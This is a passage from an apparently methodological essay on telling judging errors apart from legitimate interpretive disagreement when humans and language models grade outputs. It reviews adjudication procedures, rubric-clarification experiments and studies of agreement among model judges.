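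Judges should give their reasons together with their verdicts, because a reason they supply weeks later may not be the one that led to the verdict. One sentence is enough if it names the requirement the judge applied and what in the output met or violated it. Unlike "Weak report", a reason such as "Fail, because legislators need a recommendation and there is none" shows how the judge read the instructions and what evidence the verdict rests on.

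Some time later, each judge sees all the reasons for an item, including their own, without names. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, show why anonymity helps. In initial face-to-face discussions among three sleep technologists, they noticed that the panel sometimes favoured its most dominant members or those it considered most expert. They hid the experts' identities in their main study.

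Each judge then says whether the original verdict still stands and why. The reason matters because a judge may withdraw a verdict after noticing a false figure in the report or after coming to prefer another judge's idea of the audience, and only the first shows that the original verdict was an error. The form can offer four answers: "I overlooked or misunderstood something in the report", "I now interpret the instructions differently", "both verdicts are defensible" and "my verdict stands".

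Finally, two coders classify the causes independently, without knowing who the judges are or which of them is the expert. For the policy reports, they could use rules like these:

| What the reasons show | Classification |
|---|---|
| The judges assumed different audiences | Interpretive disagreement, if the instructions allow both and each verdict follows |
| The judges applied the same requirement, but one overlooked a relevant passage | Judging error |
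| The judges applied the same vague requirement to the same passage and drew the line in different places | Interpretive disagreement, if both cut-offs are sensible |
| A judge's reason contradicts that judge's verdict | Judging error |
| The judges could not see a source they needed | Missing information |

Without such rules, coders may use "error" to mean several different things. In the 46 argument cases, the researchers spoke of annotator errors, but usually it was unclear which side a statement supported once it was taken out of its discussion. Under the rules above, that would count as missing information, unless the instructions told labellers what to do with unclear statements.

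Coders should classify each verdict separately, because one judge may have made an error while the other followed a permissible reading of the instructions. They also need a "cannot tell" option. The evaluator should report how well the coders agreed, since their disagreements limit the precision of the result. If the two coders agree that 50 of 100 disputes come from error and 35 from interpretation, but split on the other 15, the share due to error could be anywhere from 50% to 65%, before allowing for sampling error.

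### Judges who review their own verdicts

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) let the judges themselves decide what was an error. Chew and colleagues later reanalysed the study's 500 sentence pairs. Three of the four judges were master's students in computational linguistics, and the fourth was an author of the paper. The judges could give a pair more than one of the labels "true", "false" and "neither", and they wrote 1,933 reasons in all.

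In the second round, at least a month later, the judges decided whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the judges who had given it still accepted their own reason.

In one pair, the first sentence said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second said they could cost as much as $5. One person answered "true", apparently having mixed up cents and dollars, and all four people rejected that reason in the second round. Another answered "false" because the text said cents, not dollars. That person later withdrew the answer, presumably because a minimum price doesn't determine the maximum. The label therefore counted as an error, even though two of the other three people still accepted it.

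Krippendorff's alpha for the original labels was 0.35. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers kept only labels where the judge still accepted their own reasons, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that at least two of the other three people accepted. Part of this rise, especially to 0.69, results from the method itself, because deleting labels that most people reject leaves labels that most people accept. The increase therefore does not measure how much of the disagreement came from error.

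Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that 188 items (37.6%) contained a self-identified error. That figure seems to include every item where somebody failed to confirm a reason. Under the paper's definition, a label is an error only if nobody who gave it still supported it. Only 129 of the 878 distinct labels met that definition, so at most 129 items (25.8%) can contain an error. The items also came from a collection that earlier labellers had disagreed about, so the rate would probably be lower in an ordinary sample.

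Self-review works best for slips that people recognise when they look again, and it misses misconceptions they still hold. Of the 153 reasons for "neither" that failed at least one of the two checks, 92 failed only the peer check. Self-review can also count legitimate verdicts as errors, because people may withdraw an answer after adopting someone else's interpretation, and the second-round form did not ask why they changed their minds.

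Many items still had more than one label after the researchers removed the errors. The average fell from 1.76 labels per item to 1.5.

### Researchers who assign the causes

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assigned the causes of disagreement themselves instead of asking the raters to review their verdicts. They studied MultiPref and a similar dataset of human ratings called HelpSteer2. Developers use such ratings to train reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. After excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, the researchers found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

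They developed a list of ten causes using 100 disputed pairs from each dataset:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
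| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to 161% and 162% because a dispute can have several causes. Three of the researchers also coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to test their agreement. Kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The coders were therefore moderately consistent, but they often disagreed about at least one cause.

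Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes by raters, with factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influencing more than 75% of them. Their evidence that rater mistakes don't explain most disagreements is weaker than it looks. The "errors" in the table are faults in the AI responses, such as false statements. Two raters may have disagreed because one missed a fault, which is a judging mistake, or because both noticed it but disagreed about how much it mattered. The list has no category for a rater who misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button, so the coders couldn't record such mistakes.

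A visible difference between two responses is also not necessarily why the judges disagree. If one response is long and the other short, a coder may attribute the disagreement to length when it arose because one judge missed a false statement.

Underspecified tasks are the category closest to interpretive disagreement. In one example, a user tells the AI to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as a server, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both are sensible interpretations. Disputes about length and format could reflect differences in taste or in how raters interpreted "helpful", depending on what the instructions asked.

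### Reversed decisions about legal documents

Grossman and Cormack examined actual disputes to see whether both sides had a reasonable argument. Their documents came from the 2009 evaluation that Grossman had worked on, which tested search methods on seven mock legal requests. Law students and contract lawyers first judged the relevance of about 49,000 documents. The teams taking part appealed 2,976 of these decisions. Each request had a senior lawyer who had written guidelines on what counted as relevant and who ruled on the appeals. These lawyers reversed 2,652 (89%) of the appealed decisions.

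The researchers grouped the reversed decisions by request and by the direction of the reversal. They took a random sample of 50 documents from each group, or every document if the group had fewer than 50, for a total of about 620. One of the two researchers read each document and decided whether it was clearly relevant, clearly irrelevant or "arguable", meaning that informed, reasonable people could disagree about its relevance under the request and the guidelines.

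| Senior lawyer's decision | Clearly right | Arguable | Clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Not relevant | 89% | 3% | 8% |

Only about 5% of the documents were arguable, although both researchers had expected ambiguity to explain most of the disputes. The share ranged from 0% to 20% across groups and was highest for a group about prepay transactions, a type of commodity deal.

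Some of the errors were obvious. *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), an earlier version of the study, describes an email whose sender expects to be shredding until 11am. A contract lawyer had judged it not relevant to a request about destroying documents. In an arguable case under the same request, a document discussed deleting redundant copies of some credit approval lists. The guidelines did not make clear whether deleting a spare copy counted as destruction, so either decision fit a permissible reading of them.

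The result applies to a narrow set of disputes. The sample left out 324 appeals that the senior lawyers had rejected, and teams had little reason to appeal a decision unless they expected to win. Both facts could have raised the share of clear errors. Grossman and Cormack think the selection lowered that share, because each stage of the evaluation concentrated on controversial documents. They did not examine the rejected appeals, so we can't tell from their data which way the selection shifted the share.

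Neither researcher was independent of the evaluation, because Grossman had ruled on one of the requests and Cormack had been on a participating team. Only one person coded each document, so no agreement rate exists for the study as a whole. Grossman reconsidered ten difficult documents, and she and Cormack gave the same classification to only one of them, which suggests that "arguable" is a hard category to apply. They would probably have agreed more often on the rest of the sample.

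### Why the studies reach opposite conclusions

| | Weber-Genzel and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Grossman and Cormack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the judges | Does the first sentence make the second true, false or neither? | Which AI response is better? | Is the document relevant to the request? |
| Who identified the errors | The judges | Three of the researchers | One researcher for each request |
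| What counted as an error | A label that everyone who gave it had withdrawn | A fault in an AI response that contributed to the dispute | A decision with no reasonable argument in its favour |
| Could a dispute have several causes? | Yes, because errors and several valid labels could occur together | Yes | No |
| Share attributed to error | 15% of distinct labels | 14% and 24% of disputes | About 95% of reversed decisions |

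Some of the contrast comes from the tasks. The legal guidelines ruled out many readings in advance. Under them, for example, documents only about other sports were not relevant to a request about football. People comparing AI responses had much more freedom to decide what made a response good.

Different definitions would also produce different answers for the same disputes. Suppose the 30 disputed policy reports fall into three groups. In 10 of them, the judges disagree only because they assumed different audiences. In 8, they assumed the same audience, but one judge missed a false figure that should fail the report. In the other 12, the judges assumed different audiences, and one of them also missed a false figure that should fail the report for either audience.

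Three different percentages can correctly describe the same 30 reports, depending on how the disputes are classified. A researcher who records every contributing cause would find that unclear instructions influenced 22 of the 30 disputes, or 73%. A researcher who asks whether both verdicts are defensible would count only 10 disputes, or 33%, because the other 20 involve a false figure and have only one correct verdict. If the judges are asked to review their own verdicts and recognise 15 of the 20 false figures they missed, they would report errors in 50% of the disputes.

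The most useful of these questions for measuring an overseer's accuracy is whether the overseer's verdict is defensible, because missing a false figure is an error even when the instructions are also unclear. To decide whether to rewrite the instructions, the evaluator needs to know how many disputes would disappear if all the judges had the same audience in mind. In this example, only the 10 disputes with no false figure would disappear. In the 12 mixed cases, one judge would still pass a report that should fail.

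### Disputes that remain after discussion

Letting judges respond to one another's reasons can show which disputes they are able to settle. In the main study by Schaekermann and colleagues, 36 sleep technologists working in panels of three classified 10,349 half-minute stretches of overnight recordings into five sleep stages. Panel members disagreed on 4,543 of these, or 44%.

The members then took turns reviewing the disputed stretches and could see their colleagues' earlier reasons under pseudonyms. For every decision, they had to cite at least one of 36 rules from the official guidelines and state how far the recording showed the evidence the rule required. After each member had taken one turn, 1,667 disputes (37%) remained unresolved.

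The best predictors of a lasting dispute were differences over which features of the recording mattered. If some panel members cited slow brain waves and others did not, the odds that the dispute would remain were about 167 times as high, other things being equal. Part of that association is to be expected, because slow waves are a sign of deep sleep and people who choose different stages will cite different features. The finding still helps guideline authors locate the problem, because they can check how the rules define slow waves.

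Even lasting disputes of this kind may not be about interpretation. The experts may have applied different thresholds for what counts as a slow wave, or one of them may have overlooked the waves. Differences in the display may also have caused some disputes. The odds of an initial disagreement were about 1.7 times as high when only some panel members had switched on a filter that changed how the signals looked. Rewriting the rules would not have fixed that difference in what the experts saw.

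*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) compared a loosely defined task with a well-defined one. Online workers decided whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place. Only the second task came with a formal definition. Workers who disagreed discussed the case in groups of two or three and then chose an answer individually. They could also choose "irresolvable", which reduced the pressure to agree.

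Discussion improved accuracy on the well-defined task. The researchers found no improvement among workers who only reconsidered their answers, or who saw how others had voted but not why, but these groups started with only 24 and 26 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect. *Cicero* (2018) reports an even larger benefit on a word-association task with correct answers, where arguing over several turns raised individual workers' accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%.

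But settling a dispute does not prove that it began with an error. In the 2018 study, workers were less likely to settle disputes that they attributed to fuzzy definitions, contradictory evidence or personal taste. Disputes about sarcasm, though, were no harder to settle overall than disputes about where people had lived or died. Workers can agree on one interpretation of an ambiguous review. They can also agree on a wrong answer, and were more likely to do so when they thought a case needed more expertise.

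An evaluator should keep the judges' reasons as well as the outcome. Chen and Zhang asked participants in their discussion groups to explain the criteria they had used and then write a guideline for similar cases. They did not ask the groups for a verdict on the disputed item.

### Automating the classification

Reading reasons takes time. Each of the four people in the VariErr study spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore tested whether software could find the same errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious, and the researchers counted how many of the top 100 were errors that people had identified in their own work:

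| Method | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| Best method based on how a small model learned the labels | 24 |
| Votes from 100 online workers | 35 |
| GPT-4, with access to the reasons | 46 |
| The other labellers' judgements of the reasons | 47 |

GPT-4 nearly matched the human peers on this measure, although it did less well on the ranking as a whole. It was good at finding labels that people might question, but it often mistook legitimate variation for error, which is more worrying for anyone trying to separate error from interpretation. Of the 54 labels in its top 100 that were not errors, at least 43 were valid labels for items with more than one valid answer. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may do better.

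In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) automated the writing of reasons as well. Four open-weight models wrote reasons for each possible label and then rated how well those reasons supported it. Of the 100 labels that the best setup ranked as most suspicious, 31 were errors that people had also identified.

Three of the four models gave reasons for all three labels on every item, and the fourth nearly did so, while the human labellers supported an average of 1.76 labels. A model's plausible justification for a label is therefore poor evidence that the instructions allow that label. The models rated reasons lower when shown competing ones together. Llama 3.3 70B's average rating, for example, fell from 0.85 for reasons shown one at a time to about 0.65 for reasons shown together.

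Zuo and colleagues also deleted the labels that the models classified as wrong from the human dataset and trained two small language models on the rest. These predicted the answers of a separate group of online workers more accurately than models trained on the original labels, or on the labels left after people had removed their own errors. But in almost every setup, their predictions matched the full spread of the workers' answers less closely than those of models trained on the original labels. Deleting legitimate minority answers could produce this pattern, so the higher accuracy does not show that the deleted labels were errors.

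Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, estimate the split from error rates instead of classifying individual cases. Two people who did not help to produce the reference answers label a small sample using the model's instructions. If the people depart from the reference answers at rate $h$ and the model does so at rate $m$, the share of all the model's labels attributed to ambiguity in the task is

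$$T = \frac{h}{h+m}\,m$$

The remaining $m - T$ counts as the model's own error. For graded scales, the researchers apply the formula separately to labels one level off and to labels further off.

The formula is easy to use, but it assumes the split between ambiguity and error that it is meant to measure. If people and the model both depart from the reference answers on 20% of items, $T$ is 10%, so the method attributes half of the model's departures to the task. It would give the same result if every departure came from ambiguity, or if the instructions were perfectly clear and the people had been careless. It also ignores whether the people and the model had trouble with the same items. Xu and colleagues try to limit carelessness by choosing people who know the subject and giving them unlimited time. This helps, but an evaluator still can't tell from it how many human errors remain.

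Looking at individual items avoids one of these problems. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models disagreed with people, and with one another, much more often on texts that had divided human coders. The paper takes this as a sign that ambiguity in the texts or coding instructions caused much of the disagreement. But difficult items with clear answers, such as the letter T's, could produce the same pattern.

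*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether models disagree because the requirements are ambiguous or because the models are unreliable. In the study, models decided which requirements an automated checker could verify, and they often contradicted one another. The paper argues that if the requirements were ambiguous, the models should all have been uncertain, but they gave confident, opposite answers.

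A judge that has silently chosen one interpretation can be more confident than that argument implies. Two judges who assume different audiences for a policy report may both be certain of their verdicts. The paper's other observation is stronger evidence of unreliability. The same model sometimes reversed its answer when the researchers reworded a requirement without changing its meaning. Even then, the model may have been switching between two permissible readings. The paper accepts that some of its cases have no single right answer and recommends against letting any one model decide which cases those are.

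## Judging again after the instructions are clarified

Coders who sort judges' reasons have to infer what caused each disagreement. An evaluator can test the cause more directly by clarifying the instructions, having judges grade the same outputs again, and counting how many disagreements disappear. Some would disappear even if the instructions stayed the same, so the evaluator needs a comparison group to interpret the count.

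### Three versions of the instructions

Suppose a large pool of judges grades the 100 policy reports, two judges per report, and they disagree on 30. The evaluator randomly divides the pool into three groups, and each group grades all 100 reports again. One group gets the original instructions, and another gets a version which adds that the reports are for ministry specialists. The last group gets an addition of the same length that settles nothing, such as a paragraph on why good policy writing matters. The results might look like this:

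| Instructions in the second round | Disagreements on the 30 disputed reports | Disagreements on the other 70 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Original plus text that settles nothing | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| Clarified | 7 | 5 | 12 |

Disagreement falls from 30% to 24% even with the original instructions, perhaps because the judges have had practice or know that somebody is checking. With clarified instructions it falls to 12%. Clarifying therefore accounts for 12 points of the drop, although a simple before-and-after comparison would give 18. The 12-point estimate is uncertain because there are so few reports. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 22.5 points if we treat the groups' results as independent.

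The evaluator includes the 70 undisputed reports because some disputes appear or disappear by chance. Judges with the original instructions disagree on only 20 of the 30 previously disputed reports, but they also disagree on 4 new ones. An evaluator who sent out only the disputed reports would see a third of the disputes disappear, even though the instructions hadn't changed, and would miss the new ones. Including undisputed reports also shows whether the clarification causes disputes over reports that judges previously agreed on.

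Each group needs many judges, because a single pair may be more careful than the others. Some judges also have to keep using the old wording. When a whole profession changes its criteria at once, as psychiatry did with its diagnoses, nobody is left using the old criteria for comparison.

Language models need the repetition group too, even with settings meant to make their output repeatable. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven models score outputs twice under identical rubrics, then once more with the numbers reversed, so that 1 meant excellent instead of 5. The two identical runs gave the same score for between 64% and 98% of outputs, depending on the model and benchmark. On SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B's scores matched for 98% of summaries under identical rubrics but only 81% across the two scales, after conversion,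 a drop of 17 points. GPT-5.4's dropped only 4 points, from 86% to 82%. Without the identical runs, the two models would have seemed about equally sensitive to the reversal.

The reversal changed no requirement, yet it lowered agreement by more than two points in 30 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark. A model's verdicts can shift when only the wording or layout changes, which is a good reason to include the group whose text doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

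The extra text should also contain as many examples as the clarification. If only the clarified version has examples, an evaluator can't tell whether the examples or the clarification changed the judgments. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that examples and added context tended to bring model judges closer to human ones, while more complex rubrics tended to move them further apart. The effect depended on the model. For one set of essays, a package of such edits raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all five criteria but lowered Llama 3.1's on three of them.

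### Why the remaining disagreement is not all error

Disagreement that remains after the instructions are clarified doesn't prove that judges are making mistakes. Even if a new sentence names the audience, the instructions may also ask for a "concise" report, and judges can still disagree about what counts as concise. Some judges may be unable to check a source, and others may have skipped the new sentence.

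A clarification can also introduce new vague words. In Chen and Zhang's experiments on rating toxic comments, one guideline from the discussion groups was that condescending statements were likely to be toxic, so judges then had to decide what counted as condescending.

The 12 points that clarifying removed can also include judging mistakes, because clearer instructions can prevent errors by telling judges what to check. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in AI-written reports on the security of simulated cloud systems. With two yes-or-no checks written for each system, a model judge caught 52% of the flawed reports. It caught 74% with four checks and 100% with six, and it passed 96% of the correct reports each time. When asked for an overall verdict without any checks, the same judge passed every report that left out a real security problem.

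Even an explicit rule can be worded in a way that invites mistakes. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response passes only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. *Agreement Without Alignment* describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a response consisting entirely of follow-up questions. The model correctly explained that the response failed, then marked the criterion as met. This was a judging error, because the instructions specified how to record a failure, but a positively worded criterion might have prevented it.

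Control items can show how many errors a clarification prevents. Suppose judges disagree on 10% of the controls under the original instructions and on 6% under the clarified ones, so the clarification must have reduced errors. If it reduced errors by the same amount on the real reports, about 4 points of the 12-point drop in disagreement came from fewer errors and about 8 from a shared idea of the audience. Errors would also explain only about half of the remaining 12% disagreement.

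Revised instructions may also change the standard instead of clarifying it. Asgari and colleagues asked a model to review a handwritten rubric for gaps and ambiguity. The model added requirements that were not in the task, such as advice on how to fix each problem, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Two judges who each pass only 6% of reports can disagree on at most 12%, however differently they read the rubric. An evaluator should therefore check the pass rate as well as the disagreement rate, ideally on outputs known to be good.

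Deleting a vague clause can do as much damage as adding a new one. Another rubric from Asgari and colleagues checked whether a report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. The model removed this check as too vague. Before the revision, the rubric caught every report with an omission that the rubric's author had not anticipated, but afterward it caught only 8% to 25% of them.

### Assigning opposite readings at random

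Clarifying the instructions in one way only compares that reading with the unclear original. The evaluator learns more by assigning judges at random to be told either that the reports are for legislators or that they are for ministry specialists. Before the judging starts, the author of the instructions or another expert decides which verdict is right for each audience. A judge whose verdict differs from the one for their assigned audience has made an error, because the reading is no longer in doubt. If careful judges reach opposite verdicts because they were assigned different audiences, their disagreement comes from how the instructions are interpreted.

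For a report that judge A originally passed and judge B failed, the new verdicts can be read as follows:

| Judges told "legislators" | Judges told "ministry specialists" | What this suggests about the original dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Different audiences could explain it |
| Fail | Fail | Judge A probably made an error |
| Pass | Pass | Judge B probably made an error |
| Split | Split | The fault is hard to see, or something else in the instructions is unclear |

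The second and third rows say "probably" because the original judges may have had some third audience in mind.

The design also gives an estimate for the whole set, even if nobody knows the correct verdicts. Suppose four judges grade each of the 30 disputed reports, two for each audience. Judges disagree 18% of the time when assigned the same audience and 61% when assigned different audiences. The formula for control items gives (0.61 − 0.18) / (1 − 2 × 0.18) = 0.67, so the two audiences call for opposite verdicts on about 20 of the 30 reports. Unlike a comparison based on recorded readings, this one isn't distorted if careless judges tend to pick unusual readings.

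Random assignment does not show which audience the original judges had in mind. A report may deserve a pass when judged for one audience and a fail when judged for the other, even though both original judges were thinking of legislators and one of them was careless. Evaluators can check for this if they also recorded how each judge read the instructions in the first round. The instructions must allow the assigned readings, since a strange enough reading will change almost any verdict.

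The closest existing experiment is in Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*. Nine online workers judged whether one sentence made another true, false or neither, using pairs that linguists had identified as ambiguous. They then judged rewritten versions that each spelled out one meaning. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) rose from 0.12 on the ambiguous pairs to 0.67 on the rewritten ones.

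In one pair, the first sentence said that John and Anna were married, and the second said they were not a couple. Four workers answered "false" and five "neither". When the first sentence said they were married to each other, all nine answered "false". When it said they were both married, seven answered "neither", but two answered "true".

Those two answers look like errors, because two married people may be married to each other. But someone who says that John and Anna are "both married" often means they have different spouses, so the rewritten sentence may not have been entirely clear. Another answer is harder to defend. After the researchers replaced "half of all Americans" with "exactly half", one worker still saw no contradiction with a study that had found "nearly half".

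Liu and colleagues had every worker judge the ambiguous pair first and then all the rewritten versions, rather than assigning readings at random. The contrast between the versions may have made the intended answers more obvious. The pairs were also chosen for their ambiguity, so the rise in kappa doesn't show how much disagreement in an ordinary dataset comes from ambiguity.

Model judges can take part in this design only if they respond to the instructions. The small model that rarely changed its verdict when Bagaria and colleagues reversed the grading criteria also often failed to respond to changes in the answers. When they kept the criterion fixed and replaced an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it, the model reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. If such a judge gives the same verdict for legislators and ministry specialists, we learn little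 about the report.

### Measuring individual uncertainty and group disagreement separately

Chen and Zhang's method, Judgment Sieve, uses the first round of ratings to decide what kind of clarification each item needs. Judges mark a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. If judge $i$ marks the range from $l_i$ to $u_i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the ambiguity score for an item with $n$ judges is the average width of the ranges:

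$$M_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (u_i - l_i)$$

The disagreement score depends on how far the ranges overlap. Wide ranges overlap more by chance, so the method subtracts the overlap it would expect from a randomly placed range of the same width:

$$M_d = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i}\left[\frac{\text{overlap}_{ij}}{u_i - l_i} - (u_j - l_j)\right]$$

Suppose one judge marks 0.2 to 0.4 and another marks 0.6 to 0.9. The ranges are narrow, so $M_a$ is 0.25. They do not overlap, so $M_d$ is also 0.25. An $M_d$ above zero means more disagreement than expected by chance. If the judges instead mark 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.6, $M_a$ rises to 0.40 because the first judge is unsure, but $M_d$ falls to about −0.27 because the two judges do not contradict each other.

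Items with high ambiguity scores get more context, such as the comment that a possibly toxic reply was answering. Items with high disagreement scores go to a discussion group, which writes a guideline for similar cases. Chen and Zhang tried both remedies on 50 word pairs and 50 online comments, with different workers in each condition. The 11% to 26% reductions mentioned earlier came from the most ambiguous and the most disputed tenth of the items in each task. Each tenth contained only five items, chosen for their high first-round scores. Extreme scores tend to be less extreme the next time, and no group simply repeated the task, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway. Comparing the two remedies partly controls for this. On the most ambiguous items, context reduced ambiguity significantly compared with the first round, and guidelines did not. But the difference between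 context and guidelines does not appear to have been significant, so the evidence that each remedy works only on its own kind of problem is fairly weak.

Disagreement rose slightly after context was added to every item, but these increases were not significant by the study's standard either. A real increase is still plausible, because people who understand what a commenter was replying to may find they disagree about what is toxic. On the most disputed word pairs, guidelines reduced disagreement but significantly increased ambiguity. Chen and Zhang suspect that the guidelines gave judges more to consider. If so, the wider ranges may have been an improvement, since judges who had been too sure of one score now accepted several.

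Finally, the researchers simulated the full method by using each item's first-round scores to choose which condition its ratings came from. On both tasks, average ambiguity and disagreement fell, by up to 6.4% and 8.7% respectively, but the reductions were not significant. At least 80% of the items kept their original ratings, so a large average effect was unlikely.

### Adding context to vague requests

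Sometimes the user's request is unclear, rather than the rubric. For example, the best answer to "Is coffee good for you?" is different for someone with high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used language models to add context to 1,881 such requests by writing follow-up questions and inventing answers to them. Judges then chose between responses from two AI models, with or without the context.

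For measuring the effect of clarification, the most useful comparison is between judges who saw the same responses. Agreement here means the average share of judges who chose the most popular verdict:

| Models compared | Human judges, without and with context | Model judges, without and with context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7%, 75.0% | 68.0%, 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0%, 71.3% | 64.0%, 74.6% |
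| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3%, 74.0% | 73.2%, 81.0% |

The gains were significant for model judges but not for people, who judged only 100 examples for each pair of models. In a further test, the AI models also saw the context before writing their responses. Human agreement then rose significantly for one pair, from 66.0% to 74.7%, but those judges were comparing different responses than before.

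Context also changed which model won. Without it, model judges preferred Gemini's responses to GPT-4o's by 53% to 39%. With context, they preferred GPT-4o's by 54% to 46%, although the responses were the same. Their rankings also flipped for the other two pairs, one of which had been almost tied. The human judges' rankings flipped for two of the three pairs, but only when the models writing the responses had also seen the context.

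These reversals show how much a ranking can depend on what judges assume about the user. The original ranking was not necessarily wrong, because the context was invented and another set of answers might have favoured the other model.

Settling who the user was explains only part of the rise in agreement. Before judging, human judges who received the context had to check whether each response satisfied every follow-up answer, which gave them a checklist as well as a clearer request. With the context, both human and model judges mentioned style, length and other surface features less often in their reasons. The study did not include a group with an equally long checklist of irrelevant details, which would have helped to separate the effect of the checklist from that of the clearer request.

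### Agreement on the wrong reading

Clarifying the instructions can make judges agree more with one another but less with the people whose judgement matters. Suppose the expert who supplies the reference answers for the policy reports has ministry specialists in mind, as judge B did in the opening example. Judge A, who had legislators in mind, matches the expert on 70 of the 100 reports and judge B matches on all 100, an average of 85%. If an editor now tells both judges that the reports are for legislators, they agree with each other on all 100 reports instead of 70, but each matches the expert on only 70.

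*Agreement Without Alignment* tested whether this happens in practice. The researchers broke rubrics into 75 clauses and used a panel of five model judges to find the ones that caused the most disagreement. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses after seeing examples of the disputes and the judges' reasons. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of clauses picked at random from the rest. The researchers tested the new rubrics on different items from those used to find the disputes, so the rewritten clauses could not simply reveal the verdicts.

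The results for the SummEval news summaries were:

| Rubric | Krippendorff's alpha among the judges | Correlation with experts (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Random clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092), while rewriting random clauses made almost no difference, so the extra wording and examples alone cannot explain the gain. Agreement with experts did not measurably change, though a small improvement or decline remains possible (confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

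The paper's explanation is that the editor could not know how the experts had understood each disputed clause, so it may have chosen a sensible reading that was not theirs. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, and may have found its wording especially easy to follow. Under the rewritten rubric, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 contradicted their own earlier scores more often, while the two non-Claude judges did so less often.

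The procedure did not clearly raise agreement on the other two datasets. On HealthBench, the rewritten clauses applied to only 15% of the test items, which limited how much they could change overall agreement. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, alpha rose by 0.027, less than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for an effect. They recommend using disagreements between models to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

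Models can share a view that people do not hold even when nobody has edited the rubric. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The correlations between pairs of judges were:

| What the judges rated | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
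| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Whether the answer met checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, the models agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the agreement between two people. On the checkable requirements, it was 88%. Averaging more models did not fix this, because the average moved towards the models' shared view. We cannot tell from the correlations whether the models and people understood the criteria differently or one side kept making the same mistakes. Whether an answer contains a hallucination is often a matter of fact, so shared errors are a real possibility there.

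Judges can also agree because they all overlook the same thing. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), leading models scored a pitch for a school tutoring company in China above 9 out of 10, praising its formatting and confident projections. All missed that China had banned this kind of for-profit tutoring in 2021. The researchers then had each model write down relevant background knowledge and create its own rubric before scoring. Claude 4.5 Opus lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave 9.9. The scores diverged because two of the three judges had noticed a serious problem.

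The same procedure reduced agreement more generally. The average correlation between judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for responses from one AI model and from 0.67 to 0.53 for another. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement depended on surface features such as polish and tone. But their procedure both gave the judges background knowledge and stopped them from sharing a rubric. In a separate comparison, judges who wrote entirely separate rubrics had average correlations of 0.22 and 0.25. Giving them the same five headings, such as "content" and "style", raised these to 0.54 and 0.70, even though each judge still wrote its own criteria. Some of the lost agreement therefore probably came from judges measuring different things. The study had no human ratings, so we can't tell from it whether the new scores were more accurate overall.

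## Unclear criteria and observer error in psychiatric diagnosis

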